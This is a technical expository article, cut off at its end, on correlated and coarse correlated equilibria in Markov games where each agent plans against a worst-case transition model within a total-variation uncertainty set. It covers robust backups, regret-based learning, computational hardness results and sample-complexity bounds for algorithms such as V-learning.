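# Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria in robust Markov games

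## Markov games when the transition model is uncertain

A Markov game models several agents acting in a shared environment over a series of stages. At each stage, each agent's reward and the environment's next state depend on the actions of all the agents. Game theorists have studied these games, also called stochastic games, since Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper. These games have become the standard model for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error to act in one environment. In a robust Markov game, the agents are also uncertain about the environment. They have a reference model of it, often a simulator, but know that the real environment may differ, so each agent judges its prospects by the worst outcome over a set of possible environments.

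Correlated equilibrium and coarse correlated equilibrium are two notions of stable behaviour in these games. In the better-known Nash equilibrium, the agents randomise independently and none can gain by changing only its own strategy. The two correlated notions drop the independence requirement, so the agents' actions can be correlated.

### Agents, policies and values

The game has $n$ agents, $S$ states and $H$ stages. At stage $h$, in state $s$, each agent $i$ chooses one of its $A_i$ actions, and these choices form a joint action $a$. The number of joint actions, $A_1 \times A_2 \times \dots \times A_n$, grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions. After the agents act, agent $i$ receives a reward $r_{i,h}(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$. The transition model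 is the collection of all these probabilities. The game stops after stage $H$, so an agent's total reward lies between 0 and $H$.

A joint policy $\pi$ gives, for each stage and state, a probability distribution over joint actions. It is a product policy if the agents randomise independently, but in general their actions can be correlated. For example, a policy for two agents with actions $x$ and $y$ might put probability one half on $(x,x)$ and one half on $(y,y)$. Each agent then plays $x$ half the time and the two agents' actions always match, whereas with independent coin flips they would differ half the time. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treats a joint policy as a recommendation device that draws a fresh joint action at every visit to a state and privately tells each agent its own part.

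The value of a policy to agent $i$ is the total reward that the agent can expect from a given stage and state onward. One computes it backwards from the last stage:

$$V^{\pi,P}_{i,h}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi_h(a\mid s)\Big[r_{i,h}(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi,P}_{i,h+1}(s')\Big],\qquad V^{\pi,P}_{i,H+1}=0 .$$

The inner sum is the average worth of the next state. It is the only place where the transition model enters.

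### The fishing game

An equilibrium of one transition model can fall apart in a model that is almost the same. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, show this with a game between a fisher and a police officer. The state counts the fisher's punishments from 0 to 100, and at 100 the fisher loses the fishing licence. In each round the fisher fishes legally or illegally, while the officer patrols or stays away. Legal fishing pays the fisher −1. Illegal fishing pays 0 if nothing happens, but with probability $p$ it brings a punishment, which costs 20 and raises the count by one. The officer earns 1 for staying away, 0 for patrolling while the fisher keeps to the law, and on average $3-2p$ for patrolling while the fisher breaks it. (These payoffs lie outside the range from 0 to 1, but rescaling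 would bring them inside it.)

The payoffs are the same in every state, so the future adds the same amount to each option and we can analyse a single round. The fisher's payoff is −1 for fishing legally and $-20p$ for fishing illegally, and these are equal at $p = 0.05$. In city A, where $p = 0.049$, illegal fishing has a payoff of −0.98 a round, so the fisher always fishes illegally and the officer's best reply is to patrol. The fisher loses the licence after about 2,040 rounds on average. In city B, where $p = 0.051$, illegal fishing has a payoff of −1.02, so the fisher stays legal, the officer stays away, and the count stays at 0. Each outcome is the only Nash equilibrium in its city, although the two values of $p$ differ by only 0.002.

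If both players allow for an error of 0.005 in $p$, the fisher's worst case in city A is $p = 0.054$, which makes illegal fishing cost 1.08. In city B the worst case is $p = 0.056$ and the cost is 1.12. Legal fishing without patrols is then the only robust Nash equilibrium in both cities.

This stability has limits. If the right figure for city A was 0.049, the fisher loses 0.02 a round by being cautious. The threshold has moved from 0.05 to 0.045 rather than disappeared, so two cities with nominal values of 0.044 and 0.046 would again have different solutions. Shi and colleagues also point out that $p$ affects the payoffs in their example as well as the transitions. The example illustrates uncertainty in general, while the model they go on to study treats rewards as known and only the transitions as uncertain.

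### The uncertainty set

Call the reference transition model the nominal model and write it $P^0$. To say how far another model may stray from it, one needs a distance between probability distributions. The usual choice in this literature is the total variation (TV) distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,p)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|q(s')-p(s')| .$$

The total variation (TV) distance between $p$ and $q$ is the amount of probability one must move to turn $p$ into $q$. For example, the TV distance between an 80% chance of success and a 60% chance is 0.2.

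Agent $i$ has a radius $\rho_i$ between 0 and 1 (some papers write $\sigma_i$). For each stage, state and joint action, the agent regards as possible every distribution over next states within TV distance $\rho_i$ of the nominal one. The agent's uncertainty set consists of all transition models formed by choosing one such distribution for each stage, state and joint action. Setting every agent's radius to 0 gives the ordinary Markov game, and a radius of 1 allows any transition model. Replacing TV with another distance changes the shape of these sets.

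The balls also contain distributions that give positive probability to next states that have zero probability under the nominal model. An agent with a positive radius must therefore account for the worst state in the whole game at every step, even if its simulator would never sample that state next.

Agents may choose different radii for their uncertainty sets, and even with equal radii, the transitions that are worst for one agent may not be worst for another. Papers in this area often describe the worst-case transitions as chosen by "nature", an imaginary opponent who tries to hurt an agent, and in a robust Markov game each agent faces its own nature.

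The uncertainty set has a separate ball for each combination of stage, state and joint action, so nature can choose the worst distribution for each combination independently. This property, called rectangularity, is assumed for computational reasons. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), a paper on the single-agent version of the problem, recalls that without any structure on the set, the worst-case value of even a fixed policy is NP-hard to compute or approximate. With rectangularity, one can work backwards from the last stage and solve a small minimisation problem at each step.

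### The robust backup

Write $\mathcal T_\rho(p,u)$ for the answer to that small problem. Here $p$ is the nominal distribution over next states, and $u(s')$ is what the agent can expect to earn from state $s'$ onward:

$$\mathcal T_\rho(p,u)=\min_{q:\ \mathrm{TV}(q,p)\le\rho}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,u(s') .$$

This quantity is the robust backup. An agent's robust value, its expected total reward under the worst model in its uncertainty set, then follows the same backward recursion as the ordinary value, with the robust backup in place of the average:

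$$V^{\pi}_{i,h}(s)=\sum_a \pi_h(a\mid s)\Big[r_{i,h}(s,a)+\mathcal T_{\rho_i}\big(P^0_h(\cdot\mid s,a),\,V^{\pi}_{i,h+1}\big)\Big].$$

The backup sits inside the sum over joint actions, so nature responds to each joint action separately.

Nature's best move is to shift probability from the most valuable next states, starting with the best, to the least valuable one, until it has moved a total of $\rho$ or no probability remains on more valuable states. Suppose three next states are worth 0, 1 and 3, with nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The nominal average is 1.4. With $\rho = 0.4$, nature takes the whole 0.3 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one, so the new probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the backup is 0.4.

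The same number comes out of a formula with a single unknown, the clipping level $\alpha$. Let $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest entries of $u$. Then

$$\mathcal T_\rho(p,u)=u_{\min}+\max_{0\le\alpha\le u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\Big\{\sum_{s'}p(s')\min\{u(s')-u_{\min},\,\alpha\}-\rho\,\alpha\Big\}.$$

To see why, we measure every value from the minimum and clip it at $\alpha$. The clipped values lie between 0 and $\alpha$, so moving a probability of $\rho$ lowers their average by at most $\rho\alpha$. Clipping never raises an average, so for every $\alpha$, the clipped average under the nominal model minus $\rho\alpha$ is a lower bound on the worst-case average. The largest of these bounds equals the worst-case average, and it is reached when $\alpha$ is the value of the state where nature's budget runs out. In the example, that state has value 1, and the formula gives $0.8 \times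 1 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$.

This second version of the problem, called the dual form in optimisation theory, replaces the search for a distribution over $S$ states with a search for one number, and it is enough to try 0 and the values that occur in $u$. Shi and colleagues note that a step of the robust recursion takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, up to logarithmic factors.

If there are only two outcomes, the formula collapses. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and let $p$ be the nominal chance of success. The minimum is 0, and the expression in braces becomes $p\alpha - \rho\alpha = (p-\rho)\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This is a straight line in $\alpha$. If $p$ exceeds $\rho$ the line rises and the best choice is $\alpha = 1$; otherwise the best choice is $\alpha = 0$. Hence

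$$\mathcal T_\rho=\max(p-\rho,\,0).$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, a transition that succeeds with nominal probability 0.8 has a backup of 0.6, a loss of 0.2. One that succeeds with nominal probability 0.1 has a backup of 0, a loss of 0.1, because nature needs only half its budget to rule out success. If success is worth $v$ instead of 1 and failure is still worth 0, each backup is multiplied by $v$.

The two-outcome formula also shows that a game that is zero-sum in the nominal model is generally not zero-sum once each agent plans for its own worst case. Suppose two agents compete for a prize of 1, each wins with nominal probability 0.5, and both have a radius of 0.2. Each then has a robust value of 0.3, so the robust values add up to 0.6, although the true values add up to 1 in every possible environment because somebody always wins. This matters for computation because two-player zero-sum games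 are the ones whose Nash equilibria are easy to find.

Rectangularity can make the robust value too pessimistic, as a two-stage example shows. An agent earns 1 only if it succeeds twice in a row, each time with nominal probability 0.8, so its nominal value is 0.64. With $\rho = 0.2$, the robust backup is 0.6 at the second stage and $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ at the first. Now suppose the only source of error is a crosswind that helps one move by exactly as much as it hinders the other. The success probabilities are then $0.8+f$ and $0.8-f$, with $f$ at most 0.2 in either direction, and their product never falls below 0.60. The value of 0.36 is lower because the rectangular set also contains environments in which both probabilities drop to 0.6, which the crosswind cannot produce. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the general tradeoff,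 in which restricting nature's choices makes the robust value less pessimistic but the associated problems harder.

Most of the theory of robust Markov games takes the radii of the uncertainty sets as given. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, consider sets that the modeller constructs from historical data.

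### Where the model came from

The worst-case view has several sources in game theory. Robust Markov games build on a 2006 paper by Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas on one-shot games, in which all players move once and simultaneously. John Harsanyi's older approach gives players a probability distribution over the facts they do not know. In Aghassi and Bertsimas's games, players instead know only a set in which the uncertain payoffs lie, and each chooses the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. In *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020) concede that this attitude may look paranoid, as though nature chose the facts to spite the player. They answer that the size of the set expresses how much confidence the player has in the nominal figures, and that a player with full confidence plays the ordinary game.

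Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011), in *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*, extended robust games from one stage to many and combined them with earlier work on robust planning by a single agent. Their games have an infinite horizon and discounted costs, and both the costs and the transition probabilities are uncertain. They assumed that nature chooses the uncertain data anew at each visit to a state, so players cannot learn the true environment by observing it. Under these conditions, they proved that an equilibrium exists in which every player responds optimally to the others under its own worst case.

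*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) brought the model to machine learning, applying it to agents that train in simulation and then act in the real world. Its motivating example was autonomous car racing, where policies that do well in the simulator often do worse on the track. The paper models nature as an additional player, but its algorithms handle uncertainty only in the rewards. Shi and colleagues studied uncertainty in the transitions, with a TV ball for every stage, state and joint action, and asked how many samples from the nominal model the agents need to find an equilibrium.

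## What correlated and coarse correlated equilibria ask of each agent

Suppose for now that every agent knows the transition model, so there is no worst case to consider. Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium (CE) and coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) all require that no agent can gain by deviating on its own. They differ in whether agents must choose their actions independently, as in Nash equilibrium, and in what a deviating agent knows when it chooses its action. A one-shot game, with one state and one stage, is enough to show these differences.

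### What a deviating agent knows

A Nash equilibrium has no recommendation device. An agent that deviates knows how the others randomise but receives no signal about which actions they will draw.

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium (CE) in 1974 and developed it further in 1987. A device draws recommendations from a distribution that all the agents know, and each agent sees its own recommendation before acting. As Kline, Huang and Man (2026) explain in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, each agent conditions the distribution on its recommendation to form a belief about what the others will play. The distribution is a CE if, under that belief, following the recommendation is always at least as good for each agent as any other action.

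Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed a weaker condition in 1978, which became the CCE. Before the device sends anything, an agent must now decide whether to commit to obeying it or to ignore it and play an action of its own choosing. An agent that ignores the device still knows the overall distribution but acts without the information that its recommendation would have given.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, write both conditions as linear inequalities. Let $x(a)$ be the probability that the device draws the joint action $a$, and let $u_i(a)$ be agent $i$'s payoff. Write $(b,a_{-i})$ for the joint action in which agent $i$ plays $b$ and the others play $a_{-i}$. The distribution $x$ is a CE if, for every agent $i$ and every pair of its actions $b$ and $b'$,

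$$\sum_{a_{-i}}x(b,a_{-i})\big[u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(b',a_{-i})\big]\ \ge\ 0 .$$

It is a CCE if, for every agent $i$ and every action $b'$,

$$\sum_{a}x(a)\big[u_i(a)-u_i(b',a_{-i})\big]\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The CE inequality covers only the draws in which agent $i$ receives $b$, while the CCE inequality averages over all draws. Adding up the CE inequalities over all $b$ for a fixed $b'$ gives the CCE inequality, so every CE is a CCE. Every Nash equilibrium is also a CE. In a Nash equilibrium the agents randomise independently, so the left side of the CE inequality is the probability that agent $i$ plays $b$, multiplied by the amount by which $b$ beats $b'$ against the others' play. This product is never negative, because each agent uses only actions that no other action beats. Any CCE in which the agents randomise independently is a Nash equilibrium. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so it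 also has a CE and a CCE.

If an agent has only two actions, its CCE inequality for $b'$ has only one nonzero term, which is the term in its CE inequality. In a one-shot game, the two notions can therefore differ only if some agent has at least three actions.

### A game with a useless action

Two agents each pick A, B or D. The table shows what an agent earns for its own action (row) against the other agent's action (column).

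| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **B** | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Action D is strictly dominated, because A and B both pay at least 0.2 more whatever the other agent does.

If a device draws (A,A) with probability 0.4, (B,B) with probability 0.4 and (D,D) with probability 0.2, an agent that obeys it expects a payoff of 0.8. An agent that ignores the device and always plays A matches the other agent 40% of the time and expects $0.4\times1+0.6\times0.2=0.52$. Always playing B gives the same, and always playing D gives 0. Obeying earns 0.28 more than the best of these, so the policy is a CCE. It is not a CE, because an agent told to play D knows that the other agent was also told to play D, and it can earn 0.2 instead of 0 by switching to A.

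Now let the device draw (D,D) with probability $w$ and split the rest evenly between (A,A) and (B,B). Obeying yields $1-w$ and always playing A yields $0.6-0.4w$, so the policy is a CCE for every $w$ up to $2/3$. The device can recommend a useless action two times out of three because an agent that ignores it gains by avoiding D but loses at least as much by failing to coordinate in half of the remaining draws.

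At $w=2/3$ each agent earns $1/3$, the least an agent can earn in any CCE of this game. In every CE, each agent earns at least 0.6. An agent that is told to play D always gains by switching, so a CE never recommends D. The remaining inequalities imply that each match, (A,A) or (B,B), is at least as likely as each mismatch, (A,B) or (B,A). The agents therefore match at least half the time and earn at least $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.2=0.6$. They earn exactly 0.6 in the Nash equilibrium in which each independently plays A or B with probability $1/2$.

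### Linear programs and regret

Both sets of inequalities are linear in $x$. Adding the requirements that the probabilities be nonnegative and sum to 1 gives a linear program, which standard methods solve in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. A Nash equilibrium also requires $x$ to be a product of independent distributions, which is not a linear condition. Finding one is PPAD-hard even with two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient general algorithm. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that this hardness extends to Markov games, because a one-shot game is a Markov game with a single state.

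With many agents, the payoff table becomes too large. For ten agents with five actions each, the program has nearly ten million unknown probabilities, one for each joint action, but only 200 inequalities for a CE and 50 for a CCE. But Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi proved that every game has a CE that puts positive probability on at most $1+\sum_i A_i(A_i-1)$ joint actions, which is 201 here. *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2018) shows how to find an exact CE with small support without writing out the table. The method needs a short description of the game and a quick way to compute expected payoffs when agents randomise independently.

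Agents can also reach these equilibria without solving any program. Suppose they play a one-shot game $T$ times and choose the joint action $a^t$ in round $t$. Agent $i$'s external regret for action $b'$ is the extra average payoff that it would have earned by playing $b'$ in every round while the others did what they did:

$$R_i(b')=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(b',a^t_{-i})-u_i(a^t)\big]=\sum_a x_T(a)\big[u_i(b',a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big].$$

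Here $x_T(a)$ is the fraction of rounds in which the agents played $a$. The second expression groups the rounds by joint action, and it is the left side of the CCE inequality with its sign reversed. So if no agent has a regret above $\varepsilon$, the record of play $x_T$ satisfies every CCE inequality up to $\varepsilon$. If all regrets vanish as $T$ grows, the record approaches the set of CCE.

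Internal regret leads to CE in the same way. It is the amount the agent would have gained by playing $b'$ in the rounds where it played some action $b$. Grouping the rounds then gives the CE inequality with its sign reversed. In the A/B/D game, suppose that ten rounds consist of four plays of (A,A), four of (B,B) and two of (D,D). External regret for A is $0.52-0.8=-0.28$, while internal regret for having played D instead of A is $0.2\times0.2=0.04$.

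Simple rules make these regrets vanish whatever the other agents do. James Hannan gave the first rule for external regret in 1957, so some writers call the set of CCE the Hannan set. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced regret matching in 2000. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) describes a version in which an agent plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret for that action.

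The agents need no correlation device while they learn. They draw their actions independently in every round, but their strategies move together because they respond to the same history, so the record of play is correlated. For example, if they play (A,A) in odd rounds and (B,B) in even ones, the record is correlated even though each round is a product distribution. A device can reproduce the record afterwards by picking a past round at random and sending each agent its action from that round. Play may never settle, and *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) stresses that the record approaches the set of CCE but not necessarily any one point in it.

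### Is a coarse correlated equilibrium too weak?

The A/B/D game shows why one might hesitate to accept a CCE as a prediction or a goal, and Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give a starker example. In their game, two agents try to coordinate on A or B, and each action has a copy that is identical except that its payoff is lower by $\eta$. A device draws each pair of matching copies half the time. If a match is worth 1 and a mismatch 0, an agent that obeys the device gets $1-\eta$ on average, while one that always plays A gets $1/2$. The policy is therefore a CCE for every $\eta$ up to $1/2$, even though the agents play only strictly dominated actions. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk conclude that one can often infer very little about what players will actually do from convergence to the set of CCE.

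Their own results soften the objection, because the learning rule matters as well as the limit set. Many rules, including regret matching, choose only among actions with positive regret whenever such actions exist. An action with positive regret would have earned more than the agent did. If the agent's largest regret is below $\varepsilon$, the best fixed action would have earned less than $\varepsilon$ more than the agent did, so the payoffs of these two actions differ by less than $\varepsilon$. In the A/B/D game, D's payoff is always at least 0.2 below A's, so once an agent's largest regret is below 0.2, the agent stops playing D and D's share of the record shrinks towards zero. The argument covers rules of this type but not every rule whose regret vanishes.

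In two-player zero-sum games the objection does not apply, because each agent's own distribution in a CCE is part of a Nash equilibrium. Let $v$ be agent 1's expected payoff under the CCE, so that agent 2 expects $-v$. Agent 1 cannot gain by ignoring the device, so no fixed action earns it more than $v$ against agent 2's distribution. Agent 2 cannot gain either, so none of its actions holds agent 1 below $v$ against agent 1's distribution. The two distributions are therefore optimal against each other even if the agents draw from them independently. Robust games generally lack this guarantee, because payoffs usually stop summing to zero when each agent plans for its own worst case.

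A designer who controls the device can also choose a good CCE by adding an objective to the linear program, such as maximizing the sum of the agents' payoffs. In the A/B/D game, this objective removes D. A good CCE is harder to compute when the game has many agents. According to Jiang and Leyton-Brown's 2011 paper, Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden proved that the corresponding problem for CE is NP-hard for several standard compact descriptions of games.

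One could instead require a CE, which never recommends a strictly dominated action. This protection weakens when the equilibrium is only approximate, as in any learning result. The equilibrium gap of a policy is the most that any agent can gain by a permitted deviation, and an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$. In the A/B/D game, recommending D with probability $w$ lets an agent gain at least $0.2w$ by deviating, so an $\varepsilon$-CE can still recommend D with probability up to $5\varepsilon$. The policy that puts 20% of its weight on (D,D) is a 0.04-CE.

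Even an exact CE can recommend a weakly dominated action, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Suppose two agents earn 1 each if both play $y$ and 0 otherwise. A device that always recommends $x$ to both is a CE, and indeed a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by deviating alone. Kline and colleagues exclude such cases with a refinement they call correlated perfect equilibrium. It requires recommendations to remain best responses along a sequence of slightly perturbed distributions that give every joint action positive probability. In this game, any such perturbation makes $y$ the better choice, so the refinement rules out $x$.

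### Several stages

In a Markov game a deviation can pay off many stages later. The device still draws afresh at each visit to a state, and in a CCE an agent that deviates ignores all its recommendations from the start. Write $\pi_{-i,h}(a_{-i}\mid s)$ for the distribution of the other agents' actions under the joint policy $\pi$. The best value that agent $i$ can then reach, its best-response value, follows a backward recursion that starts from zero after stage $H$:

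$$V^{\dagger}_{i,h}(s)=\max_{b}\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i,h}(a_{-i}\mid s)\Big[r_{i,h}(s,(b,a_{-i}))+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,(b,a_{-i}))\,V^{\dagger}_{i,h+1}(s')\Big].$$

The joint policy is a CCE if $V^{\dagger}_{i,1}(s)\le V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s)$ for every agent and every starting state.

For a CE, Shi and colleagues give each agent a modification rule for every stage and state, which maps each action that the device might recommend to the action that the agent plays instead. The value of the best modification is

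$$V^{\mathrm{mod}}_{i,h}(s)=\sum_b\max_{b'}\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_h\big((b,a_{-i})\mid s\big)\Big[r_{i,h}(s,(b',a_{-i}))+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,(b',a_{-i}))\,V^{\mathrm{mod}}_{i,h+1}(s')\Big],$$

and the policy is a CE if this never exceeds $V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s)$. The two recursions differ in where the maximum stands. A coarse deviator picks one action for the whole state, whereas in a CE the agent picks a separate replacement for each recommendation. A modification rule may also leave every recommendation unchanged, so the gap of a CE is never negative. The difference $V^{\dagger}_{i,1}-V^{\pi}_{i,1}$ can be negative, as it was in the A/B/D game, because a coarse deviator gives up the coordination. In the robust versions, the robust backup replaces the inner average over next states.

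Working backwards from the last stage also produces an equilibrium. At stage $H$, the agents face a one-shot game in each state, and a linear program finds a CE or CCE of it. The resulting values define the one-shot games at stage $H-1$, whose payoffs are the reward plus the expected value of the next state. The same step repeats back to the first stage. No agent can gain by deviating at stage $h$, because the policy there is an equilibrium of the one-shot game, or by deviating later, because the policy is already an equilibrium from stage $h+1$ onward.

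These recursions let a deviating agent use only the current stage and state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) point out in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that remembering the past would not help the agent if the others' policy is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and perhaps the stage. The deviator then faces an ordinary single-agent planning problem, which always has an optimal policy that is Markov and deterministic. This depends on the draws being fresh, so that past draws carry no information about future ones.

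A policy that is a CCE with a fresh draw at each stage can stop being one if the device reuses a draw. Suppose the agents play the A/B/D game twice, and the device puts probability 0.2 on (A,A), 0.2 on (B,B) and 0.6 on (D,D). Obeying gives each agent 0.4 per stage, or 0.8 in total. With a fresh draw at each stage, an agent that ignores the device gets at most $0.2\times1+0.8\times0.2=0.36$ per stage, or 0.72 in total, so the policy is a CCE. Now suppose the device makes a single draw and uses it at both stages. The distribution at each stage is unchanged, and obeying still gives 0.8. But an agent that deviates by playing A at the first stage sees the other agent's action and knows it will be repeated. At the second stage the deviator gets 1 if that action was A or B and 0.2 if it was D, which is 0.52 on average. Its total is $0.36+0.52=0.88$, which is more than 0.8, so the policy is no longer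 a CCE.

A policy may therefore depend on history, or on a random seed that the agents share at the start, but its equilibrium conditions must then cover deviations that depend on past play. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) and *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) let both best responses and modification rules depend on all past states and joint actions. For a Markov policy that makes a new random draw at each stage, their definitions agree with the stage-by-stage ones.

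### When the rule may not depend on time

The backward method needs a last stage. Many models have none and instead discount future rewards, multiplying by another factor $\gamma$ below 1 at each step. In these models one would like a stationary policy, which uses the same recommendation rule whenever a state recurs. A stationary equilibrium always exists, but Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding one is PPAD-hard, even for a CCE with two players, a discount factor of $1/2$ and a constant error. This result is for a "perfect" equilibrium, in which the condition holds from every state. If the condition only has to hold on average over the starting state, they proved hardness for errors that shrink in proportion to $1/S$, and for constant errors under an unproven conjecture about PPAD.

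The difficulty is circular because the value of tomorrow's state depends on the policy there, which is the same policy being chosen today. Daskalakis and colleagues exploit this with turn-based games, in which a single agent controls each state. They design rewards and transitions so that the probability of an action at a state encodes a value in a circuit, and any equilibrium satisfies the circuit's gates. Since only one agent acts at a time, there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, and a CCE amounts to a Nash equilibrium.

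This left open whether the hardness came only from that collapse. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, showed that it did not, using games in which one player controls all the transitions while both affect the rewards. The collapse to Nash does not occur in these games, but finding a stationary Markov CCE is still PPAD-hard. Agents can efficiently reach a CCE in the same games through no-regret learning if a shared seed picks one of many stationary policies at the start. That CCE is not Markov, because the seed correlates the agents' behaviour across states and visits, much as the repeated draw did in the two-stage example.

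Letting the rule depend on the stage removes the obstacle. Daskalakis and colleagues truncate a discounted game after about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which changes the values by at most $\varepsilon$, and solve the resulting finite-horizon game. Robust Markov games are usually studied with $H$ stages and stage-dependent policies, so the obstacle does not arise there.

### Learning without knowing the payoffs

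When agents must learn the game from samples, Nash equilibrium has a further drawback that more computing power cannot remove. Song and colleagues adapt a result that Aviad Rubinstein published in 2016 for one-shot games with $m$ players and two actions each. The learner can query any joint action and see its exact payoffs, and it must output an approximate Nash equilibrium with a fixed error. To keep its failure probability exponentially small in $m$, it needs a number of queries exponential in $m$. This rules out any method whose number of queries is polynomial in the number of players and in the logarithm of the inverse failure probability.

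This bound does not apply to CE and CCE in one-shot games, because each agent can run a regret-minimising rule over its own actions without enumerating the joint actions. For general-sum Markov games, the best guarantee before 2021, by Qinghua Liu and co-workers, needed on the order of $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where an episode is one full play of the game. The algorithm estimated the effect of every joint action, so it had the curse of multiagency, meaning that the number of samples grew with the number of joint actions, which is exponential in the number of agents.

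V-learning was the first method to avoid this for CE and CCE in Markov games. Jin and colleagues developed it as a general scheme, and Song and colleagues reached similar results independently. Each agent keeps an estimate $V_h(s)$ of its own value at every stage and state, together with a strategy over its own actions. Suppose that the game reaches state $s$ at stage $h$ for the $t$-th time. The agent draws an action from its strategy, receives the reward $r$, sees the next state $s'$ and updates

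$$V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t}.$$

The agent then caps the estimate at $H+1-h$, the most it could still earn. The bonus $\beta_t$ shrinks with the number of visits and keeps the estimates optimistic, which encourages exploration. Finally, the agent passes the loss $(H-r-V_{h+1}(s'))/H$ for its chosen action to an adversarial bandit algorithm, which adjusts the strategy at that stage and state. A bandit algorithm receives only the loss of the chosen action, and an adversarial one limits regret even if the losses change arbitrarily over time. Each agent can therefore safely run its own copy, treating the other agents as part of a changing environment without needing to know what they played.

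The method stores values of states instead of joint actions, so each agent keeps only $HS$ estimates. It also relies on $r+V_{h+1}(s')$, computed from a single next state, being correct on average, which holds because the recursion takes a plain average of next-state values. The robust backup does not, so this step does not carry over directly to worst-case values.

Jin and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, V-learning finds an $\varepsilon$-CCE in

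$$\frac{H^5S\max_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. For a CE, they replace the bandit algorithm with one that controls swap regret, the gain from the best rule that replaces each action with another. This raises $\max_iA_i$ to $\max_iA_i^2$. For ten agents with five actions each, the factor that depends on the actions falls from 9,765,625 to 5 for a CCE and 25 for a CE. The price of the stronger notion is thus one more factor of a single agent's action count, which is modest if each agent has few actions. Song and colleagues obtain the same bound for a CCE and a bound larger by a factor of $H$ for a CE.

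No method can improve much on V-learning's dependence on $S$, $\max_iA_i$ or $\varepsilon$ when learning a CCE. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) derives a lower bound of order $H^3S\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ for two-player games. The bound follows because fixing one player's policy leaves the other with a single-agent learning problem, to which known lower bounds apply. V-learning's guarantee for a CCE is larger than this bound by a factor of $H^2$.

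V-learning outputs a policy that depends on past states and on a random seed shared by the agents, so it is not a Markov policy. All stages learn at once, which means the strategy at one stage adapts to later-stage values that are still changing. To keep each strategy paired with the values it adapted to, the output policy replays parts of the training. The seed first selects an episode at random. At each state the agents reach, it selects an earlier episode that visited that state at the same stage, and every agent plays the strategy it held then. At the next stage, the seed selects from episodes before that one. Each agent can do this from its own records, whose combined size grows with the sum of the action counts instead of their product.

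Daskalakis and colleagues showed how to learn a Markov CCE with a number of samples that doesn't grow with the product of the agents' action counts. Their algorithm, SPoCMAR, learns the stages from last to first, so later values stay fixed while it learns an earlier stage. To reach the states it needs, it keeps earlier policies that visit them often enough. It uses on the order of $H^{10}S^3\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, far more than V-learning, largely because it has to reach states by playing the game. With a simulator that can start from any state, later methods such as Q-FTRL need far fewer samples.

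## Worst-case best responses and the robust equilibrium conditions

An equilibrium condition compares an agent's expected return from following its recommendations with the highest expected return it could get by deviating. In a robust Markov game, both returns are worst cases over the agent's uncertainty set, and the agent computes each worst case separately.

### The value of obeying and the value of deviating

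Write $\mathcal U_i$ for agent $i$'s uncertainty set and, as before, $V^{\pi,P}_{i,h}(s)$ for its value when everybody obeys the joint policy $\pi$ and the transition model is $P$. The robust value of obeying is

$$V^{\pi}_{i,h}(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal U_i}V^{\pi,P}_{i,h}(s).$$

For a deviation, let $\sigma_i$ be a policy that agent $i$ follows while ignoring its recommendations, and let $\sigma_i\times\pi_{-i}$ mean that the other agents still obey. The robust best-response value is

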